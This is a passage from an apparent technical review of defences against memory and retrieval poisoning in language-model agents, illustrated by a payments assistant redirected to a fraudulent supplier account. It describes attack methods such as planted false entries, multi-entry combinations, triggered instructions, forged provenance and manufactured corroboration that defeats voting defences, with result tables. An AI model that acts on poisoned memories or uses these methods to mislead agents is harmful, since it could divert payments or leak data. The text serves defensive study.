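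It's hard to say whether a real attacker would do better or worse. The language model wrote the false entries in a single pass, without tuning them to the search, but it had the exact question and the correct answer in advance. Someone who wants to redirect a payment has less to guess, because every payments assistant eventually looks up a supplier's account number.

### Why screening refused none of them

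Aegis screens a new entry in up to four stages. Software checks the entry's length and format, searches it for secrets such as passwords and card numbers, and compares it with known patterns of injected instructions. For riskier entries, such as those from an untrusted channel, a language model can then classify the text.

This screening rejected none of the 360 false entries, because they contained neither secrets nor instructions. An incorrect playlist count looks just like a correct one, so even a better classifier couldn't tell them apart without checking another source.

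### What screening does catch

Karunanidhi also tested screening on the attacks it was designed for, using 263 direct and 250 indirect prompt injections. The test also used harmless texts, including 750 ordinary instructions and 339 sentences deliberately filled with words that injection detectors react to. Recall is the share of malicious texts that a screen flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.

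| Screen | Recall, direct | Recall, indirect | False positives, ordinary text | False positives, text with trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word patterns | 14.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 0% | 6.5% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 41.4% | 66.0% | 3.9% | 42.8% |
| Aegis without a language model | 14.4% | 62.0% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
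| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 75.7% | 93.2% | 0% | 3.5% |

In *Utility Under Attack*, the version of Aegis with 83.2% recall wrongly flagged 3.5% of the sentences with trigger words. The abstract pairs that recall with a false positive rate of 1.5%, which comes from a different version.

Haiku did slightly better alone than as part of Aegis. The advantage of the other stages is speed, since they take tens of microseconds per entry and can run on everything. Their 62% recall on indirect injections came entirely from the search for secrets, which flagged 155 attack texts because they happened to contain something that resembled a password or key. The rules for spotting injected instructions caught none of the indirect injections.

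False positives can matter more than recall because most entries are harmless. Suppose an assistant considers 10,000 entries a month and ten of them contain injected instructions (both numbers are invented). Aegis with Haiku would catch about eight of the ten. It would also wrongly flag about ten harmless entries if all of them were ordinary text, or 350 if all were full of trigger words, as a security team's notes might be. ProtectAI's detector would catch about seven and wrongly flag between 390 and 4,300. An assistant that silently refuses that many entries would be of little use to a security team.

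Screening is therefore worth having to catch undisguised commands and leaked secrets, but passing it doesn't mean an entry has been checked for truth.

### Comparing a new entry with other information

Admission control, the step that decides whether a candidate entry may enter memory, can also use information from outside the entry, such as by comparing it with the text it came from. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) built a gate that prompts a language model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the source supports a candidate. The system stores the candidate only if the average rating is at least 0.7. The gate is meant to catch mistakes by the model that writes the entries, such as recording that Alice graduated in 2015 when the source says 2012.

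Half of the candidate entries in the tests were false. On short invented texts, the gate cut the false share of stored entries from 50% to 1.2%. On two sets of real conversations, where it compared candidates with what was already in memory, the false share fell only to 34% and 37%. The gate kept 58% of the true facts in one of these sets and 93% in the other. The researchers had put the correct facts into memory beforehand, so these conditions were fairly favourable.

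In the payments case, neither comparison distinguishes a false change of bank account from a genuine one. A note that the supplier has moved to account B passes a check against its source because it matches the email it came from. It fails a check against memory because it conflicts with the existing note about account A, but a note recording a genuine change would fail for the same reason.

The consistency check in *MemPoison* shows how this happens. It compares a new entry with trusted ones and calculates

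risk = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u)

Here, a is the overlap in wording with a trusted entry, s shows whether a detail such as a web domain or email address differs, and u shows whether the new entry contains words such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects any entry with a risk above 0.58. Suppose the software also treats account numbers as details, and the note about account B has an overlap of 0.6 with the note about account A. The risk is 0.27 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82, so the check rejects the note regardless of whether the supplier or a thief sent the email.

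A model can also give each candidate a trust score. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tested this with a medical-records agent, combining a model's judgement with checks on the answer and the code. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those were malicious. A second filter at retrieval, which excluded entries with scores below 0.5, would have removed none of them. Both models are old by now, but a retrieval filter that reuses the scores assigned at storage will repeat the storage filter's mistakes whichever model is used.

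Other designs filter entries by different criteria. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) weighs an entry's reliability, usefulness, redundancy and recency. Zhang and Li point out that usefulness and recency can't separate a true date from a false one, since the two dates are equally relevant and new. *MEMSAD* (2026) tests a scheme in which the operator adds a hidden statistical pattern to the wording of every legitimate entry and rejects entries without it. The operator must control everything that writes to the store, and the pattern, like a signature, doesn't show that an entry is true.

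### Entries that become harmful later

A check at storage has to judge an entry before anyone knows which other entries will accompany it or what the user will ask. *MemPoison* tests what attackers can do with this, using 1,227 cases that its researchers reviewed by hand:

- **A single harmful entry** might say that a company's software service has moved to the attacker's address.
- **A harmful combination** spreads the claim over several entries. In the payments case, separate notes could say that a supplier now has two accounts, that it uses the newer one for large invoices, and that the newer one is account B.
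- **A harmful entry with a trigger** has no effect until a particular situation comes up. For example, a note might tell the agent to send a copy of the month-end report to an outside address.

The researchers ran the cases on ten models and three kinds of memory. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Single entry | Combination | Trigger |
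|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Prompt-injection detector | 13% | 30% | 35% |
| Consistency check at storage | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language model as judge at storage | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Consistency check, novelty filter and lower ranking together | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The checks at storage worked much better here than Aegis's screening did against Karunanidhi's false statements, partly because many of the individual entries are openly suspicious, such as one giving a new address for a company's software service. The consistency check also had trusted entries to compare them with, which text screening lacks.

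They were less effective against combinations and triggers, because each entry can look reasonable by itself. Ranking less trusted sources lower made almost no difference to single entries but cut the success of combinations by two thirds, because the agent retrieved only three entries at a time and a combination fails if any part is missing. When all the parts were retrieved, they influenced the answer in 84% of cases.

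These filters can make an agent fail at tasks that depend on a genuine update. The main results don't show this because their attack-free tasks relied on information that the agent already had, which the consistency check let in without examining it. Accuracy on those tasks stayed between 93% and 94% for every defence in the table. As a control, the researchers rejected every new entry. Attacks then succeeded only 3.7% of the time, but the agent completed only 2.2% of the tasks that needed a legitimate update. Where a filter had an adjustable threshold, the researchers set it to keep about 85% of legitimate entries, so roughly one in seven could be lost.

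The search method also affected how often attacks succeeded. On the memory product Mem0, with 500 unrelated records in the store and no added filter, attacks succeeded about 21% of the time when the system searched only by closeness of meaning. Adding keyword matching raised this to around 40% and reduced normal accuracy. An operator choosing between search methods can test this before adding a filter.

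### How far trust can outweigh similarity

When Aegis retrieves entries, it adds a bonus for trust to the similarity score:

score = w_s · similarity + w_t · trust + other terms

The weights w_s and w_t set how much each part counts. The trust value comes from the entry's channel. It is 0 for untrusted entries, 0.5 for unknown entries, 0.7 for internal entries, and higher for privileged and system entries.

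Take an internal entry and an untrusted one whose other terms are equal. The internal entry ranks higher if

w_s · s_internal + w_t · 0.7 > w_s · s_untrusted

Subtracting w_s · s_internal from both sides and dividing by w_s gives

s_untrusted − s_internal < w_t · Δprior / w_s

where Δprior is the difference between the two trust values, here 0.7. The right-hand side is the margin. If the untrusted entry's lead in similarity is smaller than the margin, trust decides the order. If the lead is larger, similarity does.

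Aegis ships with w_s at 0.60 and w_t at 0.15, so the margin is 0.175. Karunanidhi's false entries led the genuine evidence by 0.32, nearly twice as much. Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 raises the margin to 0.544. The effect on individual entries looks like this:

| Entry | Similarity | Trust | Score, standard weights | Score, stronger trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True internal entry | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
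| False outside entry | 0.82 | 0 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| True outside entry | 0.90 | 0 | 0.540 | 0.405 |

The false entry scores higher than the true internal one with the standard weights, but the true internal entry ranks first with the stronger trust weight. However, the true outside entry now scores 0.405, below any internal entry with a similarity of 0.50, even one that has nothing to do with the question. Even a perfect match from outside would score 0.45, less than an internal entry with a similarity of 0.46, and a store full of conversations on related subjects will usually contain many such internal entries.

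In the attack on the 120 questions, the standard weights raised accuracy from 30% with no defence to 31.7%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The stronger trust weight raised it to 47.5%. False entries ranked first for only 2% of questions but still filled 8.8% of retrieved places.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works well, but measured only these two settings. The arithmetic supports the conclusion for attacks of this strength. A weight that stops them needs a margin above 0.32, which also ranks any true outside entry below every internal entry that is less than 0.32 behind it. The damage depends on how many internal entries come that close, which will vary with the encoder and the collection.

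Multiplying the similarity score by a trust factor has the same problem as adding a bonus. The source weighting in *MemPoison* multiplies the relevance of a tool's output by 0.4, so a true outside entry with a relevance of 0.90 would drop to 0.36 and rank below any full-weight entry with a relevance above 0.36.

### When the evidence itself is untrusted

In this attack, the untrusted entries were exactly the false ones, so a filter that removed all untrusted entries would have looked perfect. Karunanidhi therefore built two more collections for the same 120 questions and wrote down a prediction before running them.

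In one collection, about 19% of the entries were untrusted but harmless and another 1.2% were false, so around 94% of the untrusted entries were harmless. The other collection had no false entries, but the entries containing the correct answers had arrived through an untrusted channel.

| Collection | Accuracy, no trust weighting | Accuracy, stronger weight | Evidence retrieved, no trust weighting | Evidence retrieved, stronger weight |
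|---|---|---|---|---|
| False entries among harmless outside ones | 31.7% | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Evidence from outside, no false entries | 85.8% | 4.2% | 99.2% | 0% |

The improvement to 70% is probably the best case, and Karunanidhi treats it as an upper limit. None of the harmless outside entries contained an answer, so excluding them also removed irrelevant material.

The fall to 4.2% is the worst case, since a real system would rarely get all its evidence from outside. The loss should be roughly proportional to the share of questions that depend on outside evidence, so if that share is a tenth, the system would lose about a tenth of its correct answers. A company that mostly learns its suppliers' account numbers from emails could lose a large share of the answers it needs for payments.

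The failure was at least easy to notice, because in 96% of its answers the model reported that the information was missing instead of making something up. A payments assistant that can't find an account number is safer than one that pays the wrong account. But an attacker could use this failure to hide true information, for example by getting the system to label a legitimate source as untrusted. A cautious default in a new import script could do the same by accident.

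*Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) cites this result and examines a similar drawback when agents act, counting the details they lose and the extra questions they ask.

### Limiting the number of untrusted entries

Karunanidhi suggests replacing the trust bonus with a cap on how many untrusted entries can be retrieved, while keeping some places available for them. An attacker couldn't get past the cap by raising an entry's similarity, and genuine outside evidence wouldn't disappear completely. Karunanidhi didn't build or test this, and nobody seems to have published a test since.

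In the original attack, three of the 15 entries retrieved for each question were false, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. A cap of one would have removed two of them, but the remaining place would have gone to the best match, which in that test was always false. If the true evidence also came from outside, it would have been excluded. A cap of one could also prevent the system from correctly answering questions that need several pieces of outside evidence.

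Zang, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory*. They gave an agent five entries per question and controlled how often one of them was harmful, while a helpful entry was present 80% of the time. When the harmful entry appeared in 20% of cases, the attack succeeded 13% of the time. When it always appeared, the attack succeeded 63% of the time. The test used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and one type of attack. The results suggest that a single harmful entry is often enough for an attack to succeed, in which case a cap of one would limit the damage much less than intended.

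Retrieving fewer entries has a clearer drawback, because it also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Zang and colleagues also tested four existing memory systems and raised the number of retrieved entries from one to seven. Accuracy without an attack rose from 25–29% to 53–64%, while attack success rose from 5–12% to 36–54%.

Storing less information appears to offer a better trade-off between security and accuracy. Mem0 kept about 37% of the information in each interaction and LangMem kept about 75%. Both were about 53% accurate without an attack, but attacks succeeded 33% of the time on Mem0 and 47% on LangMem. The products differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that storing less made the difference. In a controlled test with 11 models, a language model ranked each piece of information by its likely usefulness, and the system stored only the highest-ranked portion.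 Attacks generally succeeded less than 10% of the time when the system stored up to half of the information, and between 37% and 64% of the time when it stored everything. However, accuracy without an attack kept rising as the system stored more, so storing less still reduced accuracy.

Quarantine is stricter than a cap because it keeps untrusted entries in the store but never retrieves them. In the same study, it almost completely stopped attacks that arrived through tools, with little loss of accuracy. The helpful information presumably came from trusted sources, which was not the case in Karunanidhi's collection with outside evidence. Quarantine gave limited protection against MINJA, which attacks through an ordinary user account, because there is less reason to distrust what a system's own users say.

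### A provenance gate that worked

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, got much better results from a filter that uses provenance. Their system, CURATOR, manages the memory of agents that run on small devices and share what they learn with each other. It scores each entry as

score = (V − λH) / b

where V is the entry's expected usefulness, H is its risk of harm, b is its size in bytes and λ sets how heavily the risk counts. An agent accepts an entry from another agent only if the score is above a threshold.

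With four poisoned entries in the shared memory, attacks succeeded 75% of the time without the filter and never with it. This protection depended on provenance. When Wu and colleagues removed provenance from the risk score, attacks again succeeded 75% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

CURATOR's formula subtracts a penalty from a measure of usefulness, much as Aegis trades trust against similarity, but CURATOR had a wide range of workable settings. Attacks failed once λ reached 1, and accuracy began to suffer only above 4. Aegis penalises every untrusted entry equally, while CURATOR's penalty also depends on how much an entry reads like an instruction and how often it has renewed itself across sessions. A genuine entry from another agent has an outside origin but doesn't read like an instruction or renew itself, so it gets a smaller penalty and passes. In a test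 with two robot arms and a central computer, task quality was about 99% whether the agents accepted everything or used the filter, so the filter wasn't blocking much that they needed.

The attacks also differed. Wu and colleagues explain the result by saying that poisoned entries score high because they resemble instructions. Karunanidhi's false statements contained no instructions. Some of the poisoned entries in the CURATOR test followed the style of PoisonedRAG, which doesn't need instructions either, so the gate may catch more than this explanation suggests. But nobody has tested the gate on Karunanidhi's entries, and a plain false statement from another agent would have the same features as a plain true one.

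The gate also depends on correct origin labels. When an attacker forged an entry's origin to make the entry appear to be the agent's own, up to 30% of attacks succeeded with 15 poisoned entries. The tests used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on tasks such as household simulations and chains of tool calls, where a harmful entry usually has to tell the agent to do something. Because a harmful entry about a supplier only has to state an account number, the email about account B can arrive once and give no command, which would leave its origin as almost the only evidence the gate could use.

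## Combining sources so that no single entry decides

Most filters check entries one at a time. A system can also compare several entries on the same question, so that one false entry can't determine the answer on its own.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, a system that has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. Most later work on voting builds on RobustRAG.

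### How RobustRAG combines ten answers

The simplest version of RobustRAG works with any language model:

1. The system retrieves k passages, usually ten, and gives each one to the model in a separate call along with the question. The model has to reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't contain an answer.
2. Software discards those replies and extracts keywords from the rest. It counts a keyword once per reply, so a passage that repeats a false answer fifty times adds only one to the count.
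3. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold.
4. The model answers the question again, using only the surviving keywords.

Xiang and colleagues count keywords because two replies can give the same answer in different words. If n replies remain after step 2, the threshold is

μ = min(αn, β)

For short factual questions, α is 0.2 and β is 3. With ten usable replies, the threshold is 2, which removes any keyword found in only one reply. With five or fewer, the threshold is at most 1, so a keyword from a single false passage reaches the last step.

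Another version adds up the model's probabilities for the next token across all the passages. It loses less information in long answers but needs access to those probabilities.

With ten passages, the keyword version makes 11 model calls instead of one. The first ten are short and can run at the same time. On one GPU, the two versions took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system.

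### How many false passages a majority survives

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG uses a plain majority vote. Suppose ten passages mention the supplier's account, nine give A, one gives B, and A is correct. Each poisoned passage that displaces a correct one takes a vote from A and adds one to B. With R right votes, W wrong votes and x replacements,

lead = (R − x) − (W + x) = R − W − 2x

| Replacements | Votes for A | Votes for B | Lead |
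|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The majority survives three replacements and ties at four. A poisoned passage that displaces an irrelevant one narrows the lead by only one.

### What the certificate covers

Tests cover only known attacks, so for each test question Xiang and colleagues calculated the worst answer any attacker could cause by adding a given number of passages. They assumed the attacker could write anything, place the passages at any rank and know exactly how the defence works.

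This calculation is possible because each added passage can raise a keyword's count by at most one. Only keywords near the threshold are in doubt, so software can try every combination of them and certify the question if all the resulting answers are right. In a majority vote, the correct answer's lead among the remaining clean passages must exceed the number of added ones.

The table gives accuracy for the keyword version with Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 100 questions from each dataset. The system retrieved ten passages, one of which was false in the attack and certificate columns.

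| Questions | Ordinary system, PoisonedRAG attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, PoisonedRAG attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news (RealtimeQA) | 16% | 71% | 72% | 38% |
| Google queries (Natural Questions) | 41% | 61% | 64% | 26% |

The ordinary system scored 69% on the news questions without an attack, so RobustRAG didn't reduce normal accuracy there. On a multiple-choice version of those questions, RobustRAG's accuracy was 81% without an attack, and its certified accuracy was 71%.

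Calculating the certificate requires the correct answer and the clean passages, so an operator can do it for a test set but not for a live answer about account B. The certificate also assumes a limit on the number of false passages, and certified accuracy on the news questions fell to zero when five of the ten could be false.

### Keeping the largest group that agrees

Reducing passages to keywords works badly for longer answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies, an ordinary system scored 81 out of 100 and RobustRAG scored 61. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the separate answers only to choose passages. Its system scored 80 on the same task.

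ReliabilityRAG also answers from each passage separately and drops the passages that don't help. A small model trained to recognise contradictions then compares every pair of answers, which takes 45 comparisons for ten passages. Software builds a graph linking any two passages whose answers conflict, and finds the largest set of passages with no links between them (a maximum independent set). If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages. The answering model receives the full text of the passages in the chosen set.

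Shen and colleagues tested this on 100 news questions with GPT-4o-mini. In the attack, they replaced one of the ten passages with a false one.

| System | No attack | False passage ranked first | False passage ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

Another test used Mistral-7B, with injected commands in four of the ten passages. ReliabilityRAG answered correctly about 52% of the time and RobustRAG about 26%. All ten passages contained the correct answer before the attack, which is unusually favourable.

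Time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with Mistral-7B, almost entirely because of the extra model calls. For 50 passages, the system instead draws 20 samples of two passages each, favouring higher-ranked passages, and compares the 20 answers, which takes 21 calls rather than 51.

ReliabilityRAG provably selects exactly the true passages if the contradiction checks are always right, the true passages all agree, and fewer than half of the passages are false. Another proof allows for mistakes in the checks, but it requires a large number of passages, with at most one in five false. For smaller numbers, Shen and colleagues ran simulations in which the checks missed 20% to 40% of real contradictions and reported a few that did not exist. The chosen set almost always excluded false passages when up to about three of ten were false, a limit similar to that of the simple vote.

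Preferring higher ranks assumes that attackers find it hard to reach the top of the results. That is reasonable for a web search engine after decades of work against spam, but not for a store that ranks entries by similarity, since Karunanidhi's false entries came first for every question. Shen and colleagues suggest other signals for company documents, including the author's seniority and the date of the last update. The date would favour the email about account B.

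### Where voting fails

Voting needs several passages that answer the question, but often few do. In the three question sets that Shen and colleagues used, only 19% to 31% of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer. Suppose three of ten retrieved passages support the right answer and the other seven don't address the question. If two poisoned passages displace two of the right ones, the false answer wins by two votes to one. If the supplier's account number appears in only one contract, one false email is enough to tie the vote.

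Retrieving more passages helps only if the collection has more correct ones to find. Zhang, Xin and colleagues varied the number of retrieved passages and found that most attacks on the original Natural Questions collection worked well at every setting. In the expanded collections, retrieving more passages brought in more planted texts but also many correct passages, so the attacks didn't succeed more often.

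Some questions also require several documents. If someone asks which account to use for an invoice, the invoice may name only the supplier and the contract may give only the account. A model that reads the two documents separately would have to reply "I don't know" both times. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such a question into simpler ones and voting on each, but they didn't test this.

RobustRAG can also put several passages in each call. In one test, using groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss of normal accuracy. But ten passages then make only four groups, so two false passages in different groups can spoil half the votes.

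An attacker who supplies most of the retrieved texts wins the vote. This probably explains why RobustRAG only halved PoisonedRAG's success rate in the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, where planted texts made up nearly all the retrieved texts. Cui and Liu (2026) warn in *Needle-in-RAG* that voting defences may become less effective when poisoning is dense or carefully designed.

### Comparing an agent's memories

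*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agent memory. For each request, the agent retrieves several memories, four by default, and writes out the reasoning each one would lead to. The system reduces each piece of reasoning to a chain of facts and relations, and drops any memory whose chain differs too much from the others. It keeps the rejected reasoning in a separate list of lessons, which the agent consults before acting.

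Without a defence, all AgentPoison attacks succeeded in a medical-records task. The abstract of the A-MemGuard paper reports that its defence cuts attack success by over 95%. That matches the retrieval stage of this task, where the success rate fell to about 2% or less. The share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish fell less, to between 6% and 36% depending on the model and search method. On general-knowledge questions with GPT-4o-mini, A-MemGuard cut the success rate of a MINJA-style attack from 67% to 26%.

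Accuracy on ordinary medical-records requests changed by anywhere from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 12. Wei and colleagues varied the number of retrieved memories in only one configuration. Raising it from two to eight cut the attack success rate from 42% to 4% and raised ordinary accuracy from 47% to 66%. These results assume that only a small fraction of the memories are malicious.

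In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) object that an attacker can manufacture the agreement. Their attack plants false records of checks the agent supposedly completed, then adds more records that cite the earlier ones. The false records then form the majority, and an honest record would be the outlier.

Each task had 50 simulated trials. Against A-MemGuard, the attack succeeded every time on a health-records task, 46% of the time on question answering and 38% on shopping. Without any defence, the rates were 100%, 52% and 48%, so A-MemGuard's comparison across memories added little protection. The attacker could write to memory directly and mark the entries as the agent's own verified work. The attacked runs also appear to have started from an empty memory, which would have left A-MemGuard without a majority of honest entries to compare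 against. The test shows what happens once an attacker has the majority, but not how hard it is to get one in an established store.

Comparison is also impossible when only one memory is relevant. The adapted version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check in this case. An operator using such a defence should find out how it handles a single record, because silently skipping the check would let a lone false account number through.

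### Why copies are not corroboration

Voting treats every passage as a separate piece of evidence. To see why this can mislead, suppose the odds that account B is genuine start at 1 to 9, or 10%. Suppose also that an independent confirmation is four times as likely to appear if B is genuine as if it is false. Each one then multiplies the odds by 4:

| Evidence for B | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
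| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One confirmation | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two independent confirmations | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| One confirmation and a copy of it | 4 to 9 | 31% |

The copy changes nothing because it would exist whether B was genuine or not. In general, the factor for a second message is

P(second message | first message, B genuine) / P(second message | first message, B false)

For an exact copy, both probabilities are the same, so the factor is 1. For a message that relies partly on the first, the factor is in between. A factor of 1.5 raises the probability from 31% to 40%. A system that counted three copies as three independent confirmations would reach 88%, which is why the manufactured corroboration that Louck describes is worth an attacker's effort.

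Two messages can also depend on each other without sharing any wording, as when the same thief writes both.

### Finding an independent source

A practical test of independence is to suppose that the first message is fraudulent and ask whether the second source would still support it:

| Possible confirmation of account B | Would it still support B if the email were fraudulent? |
|---|---|
| A reply from the same email address | Yes, because the thief may control the address |
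| A call to the number in the email | Yes, because the thief chose the number |
| An invoice attached to the email | Yes, because the same person sent it |
| A colleague who received the same email | Probably, because the colleague may know nothing else |
| A call to a number on file since before the email | Probably not, because it reaches the supplier another way |

The phone number needs its own source. If someone updated it last month from another email, the call may reach the thief. The clerk should also ask the supplier to read out the account number, because a busy person asked "Is it B?" may say yes without checking. A record that other people maintain separately can also work, as the company directory did in Kwon's access-control test.

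Software can use provenance to avoid some double counting. Before a vote, it can group passages by author, source document and parent entry, and give each group one vote. Ten web pages copied from one press release then count once, provided the records show where they came from. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, looks for signs of coordination in the metadata of retrieved entries, not only in their content. Neither method can prove that two apparently unrelated authors aren't working together.

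*Before It Persists* describes a memory system that applies a similar test before an entry gains influence. The system stores an observation as evidence, and treats it as a belief only if it has enough independent support and doesn't conflict with other information. Like other checks against stored entries, this test holds back a genuine change of account, so someone has to be able to resolve the conflict after a phone call.

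The same problem affects the vote of nine to one. If the nine passages for account A are invoices from before the email, they would all list A whether or not the supplier has since changed banks. They are good evidence that A was once correct but almost no evidence that it still is, and a tenth old invoice would not change that. The system should therefore compare the dates of the passages before counting them, and report the conflict instead of choosing A by majority.

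## Checks before an action that matters

When the payments assistant's sources conflict over accounts A and B, a gate can hold the payment until someone settles the question. But a gate that held every action would leave staff doing the assistant's work, so the operator has to choose which actions it covers.

### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. Under this framework, software blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement for a coding agent. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because version control lets people review the edits. Most other actions go to a second model that can block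 them.

For the payments assistant, the sorting might look like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices or draft a payment | Yes | None |
| Pay a confirmed account a usual amount | Sometimes | Automatic limit on the amount |
| Pay a new account | Rarely | A person confirms |
| Change the account on file | Yes, but later payments will use the new one | A person confirms |
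| Give someone access to financial records | Only the access, not what they have already read | A person confirms |
| Send data outside the company | No | A person confirms |

Letting the assistant draft freely is safe only if the gate checks again when a draft becomes a payment. Otherwise the assistant could put account B in a draft payment sheet, and a clerk could upload the sheet to the bank without looking at the account number.

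A harmless-looking last step can also complete a harmful series of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name are both fine, so a gate can catch the problem only if it has a record of what went into the file.

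### Labels against enforcement

Formal designs can guarantee that an untrusted entry never authorises an action by itself, but they don't establish how much of a burden the check is in daily use, or whether a capable model would be careful enough if it simply saw the trust labels. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Radhika Motwani investigated both questions by testing six current models in November 2026.

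Each run simulated 60 sessions of an office assistant that kept payout accounts, billing contacts and report recipients for 20 invented companies. The user stated 20 of these details directly, and another 15 true details arrived only in outside documents, such as a supplier's email. Other documents contained 30 planted items, and each was followed 1 to 40 sessions later by a request on the same topic. Five runs gave 150 planted items per model, divided equally into three kinds:

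- **Extra action:** a standing instruction to copy material to an outside address
- **Override:** a value that contradicts one the user stated
- **Gap filler:** a value for a detail the user never gave

Motwani ran every model under three conditions. One had no defence, and entries carried no source. In another, software labelled the user's statements as trusted and labelled as untrusted anything the model noted after reading an outside document in the same session. The model could see these labels but was free to ignore them.

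With enforcement, the software also stopped untrusted entries from starting an action or overriding something the user had said. If a requested action depended on an untrusted value, the software showed the user the value and its source, and the user decided whether to approve it. A simulated user approved every correct value and one in ten of the planted values.

The table gives the share of planted items that each model saved, and the share that later caused a wrong action under each condition.

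| Model | Saved, no defence | Wrong action, no defence | Wrong action, labels | Wrong action, enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Without a defence, most of the spread between models came from what each one saved. Once an item was in memory, it usually worked, and the saved and successful shares never differ by more than 15 points. Wording made a large difference to what was saved. The five models other than Llama saved something from only 34 of 290 bluntly worded documents (12%), such as ones with an order to ignore an earlier setting, but from 132 of 250 plainly worded ones (53%). The email about account B is plainly worded.

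Refusing to save information can also leave a model without details it needs later, however. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight genuine payout accounts that arrived in outside documents, and Claude Haiku 5.5 saved three. Even without an attacker or any added defence, these two models lacked the detail they needed for about one request in twenty.

Labels worked well when a trusted entry was available. In all 990 cases where a model could see both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it used the trusted one. The models differed when only untrusted entries were available. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never acted on one in 566 cases, while Terra did in 145 of 214 and Llama in 347 of 349.

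These results are better than Kwon's with passive "unverified" tags, which some older models ignored. But an operator can't tell in advance how a particular model will treat a label, and an update could change the model's behaviour. Enforcement makes the protection much less dependent on the model.

Every attack that succeeded on Llama under enforcement was one the simulated user had approved. Motwani varied how careless this user was. When it approved no planted values, no attack succeeded on any model. When it approved half of them, attacks succeeded 15% of the time on Llama and 4% on Terra, but never on Sonnet, Gemini or Haiku, because those models asked for the missing detail instead of proposing the planted one. Llama's rate is well below half, probably because the rules block extra actions and overrides automatically, so the user is asked to approve only gap fillers.

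### The cost when nobody is attacking

Motwani then repeated the runs without the planted items. With enforcement, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user. Without the defence, three of the models completed 100% and the others between 89% and 98%.

The figure is the same for every model because it comes from the workload. Each of the 15 true details from outside needed one exchange with the user, the first time an action depended on it. After that, the system stored the detail as the user's own statement. Each run had 105 requests, so the share that needed the user was

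15 / 105 ≈ 14%

The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts the assistant uses, not on how often it uses them. For example, a hypothetical company that learns 40 account numbers by email and makes 2,000 payments a year would need 40 exchanges, equal to 2% of its payments. Each change of account would add another exchange. This test doesn't cover such changes because its facts stayed the same.

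Llama proposed the untrusted value, which triggered about ten confirmation prompts per 100 requests. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku instead asked the user for the detail on 9% to 13% of requests. Confirming a value is quicker, but an open question may be safer for a bank account because the user has to find the number instead of agreeing to one on the screen. The open question loses this advantage if the user looks up the number in the same fraudulent email.

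Untrusted entries also expired after 20 sessions. Expiry limits how long a planted item can stay in memory, but it deletes true details too. Sonnet, Gemini and Llama had every detail they needed when there was no defence, but with enforcement the detail was missing for 1% to 4% of their requests.

### Why careful models asked again

With labels but no enforcement, the careful models completed fewer requests without the user's involvement. Sonnet and Haiku completed 75% and Gemini completed 70%, compared with 86% under enforcement.

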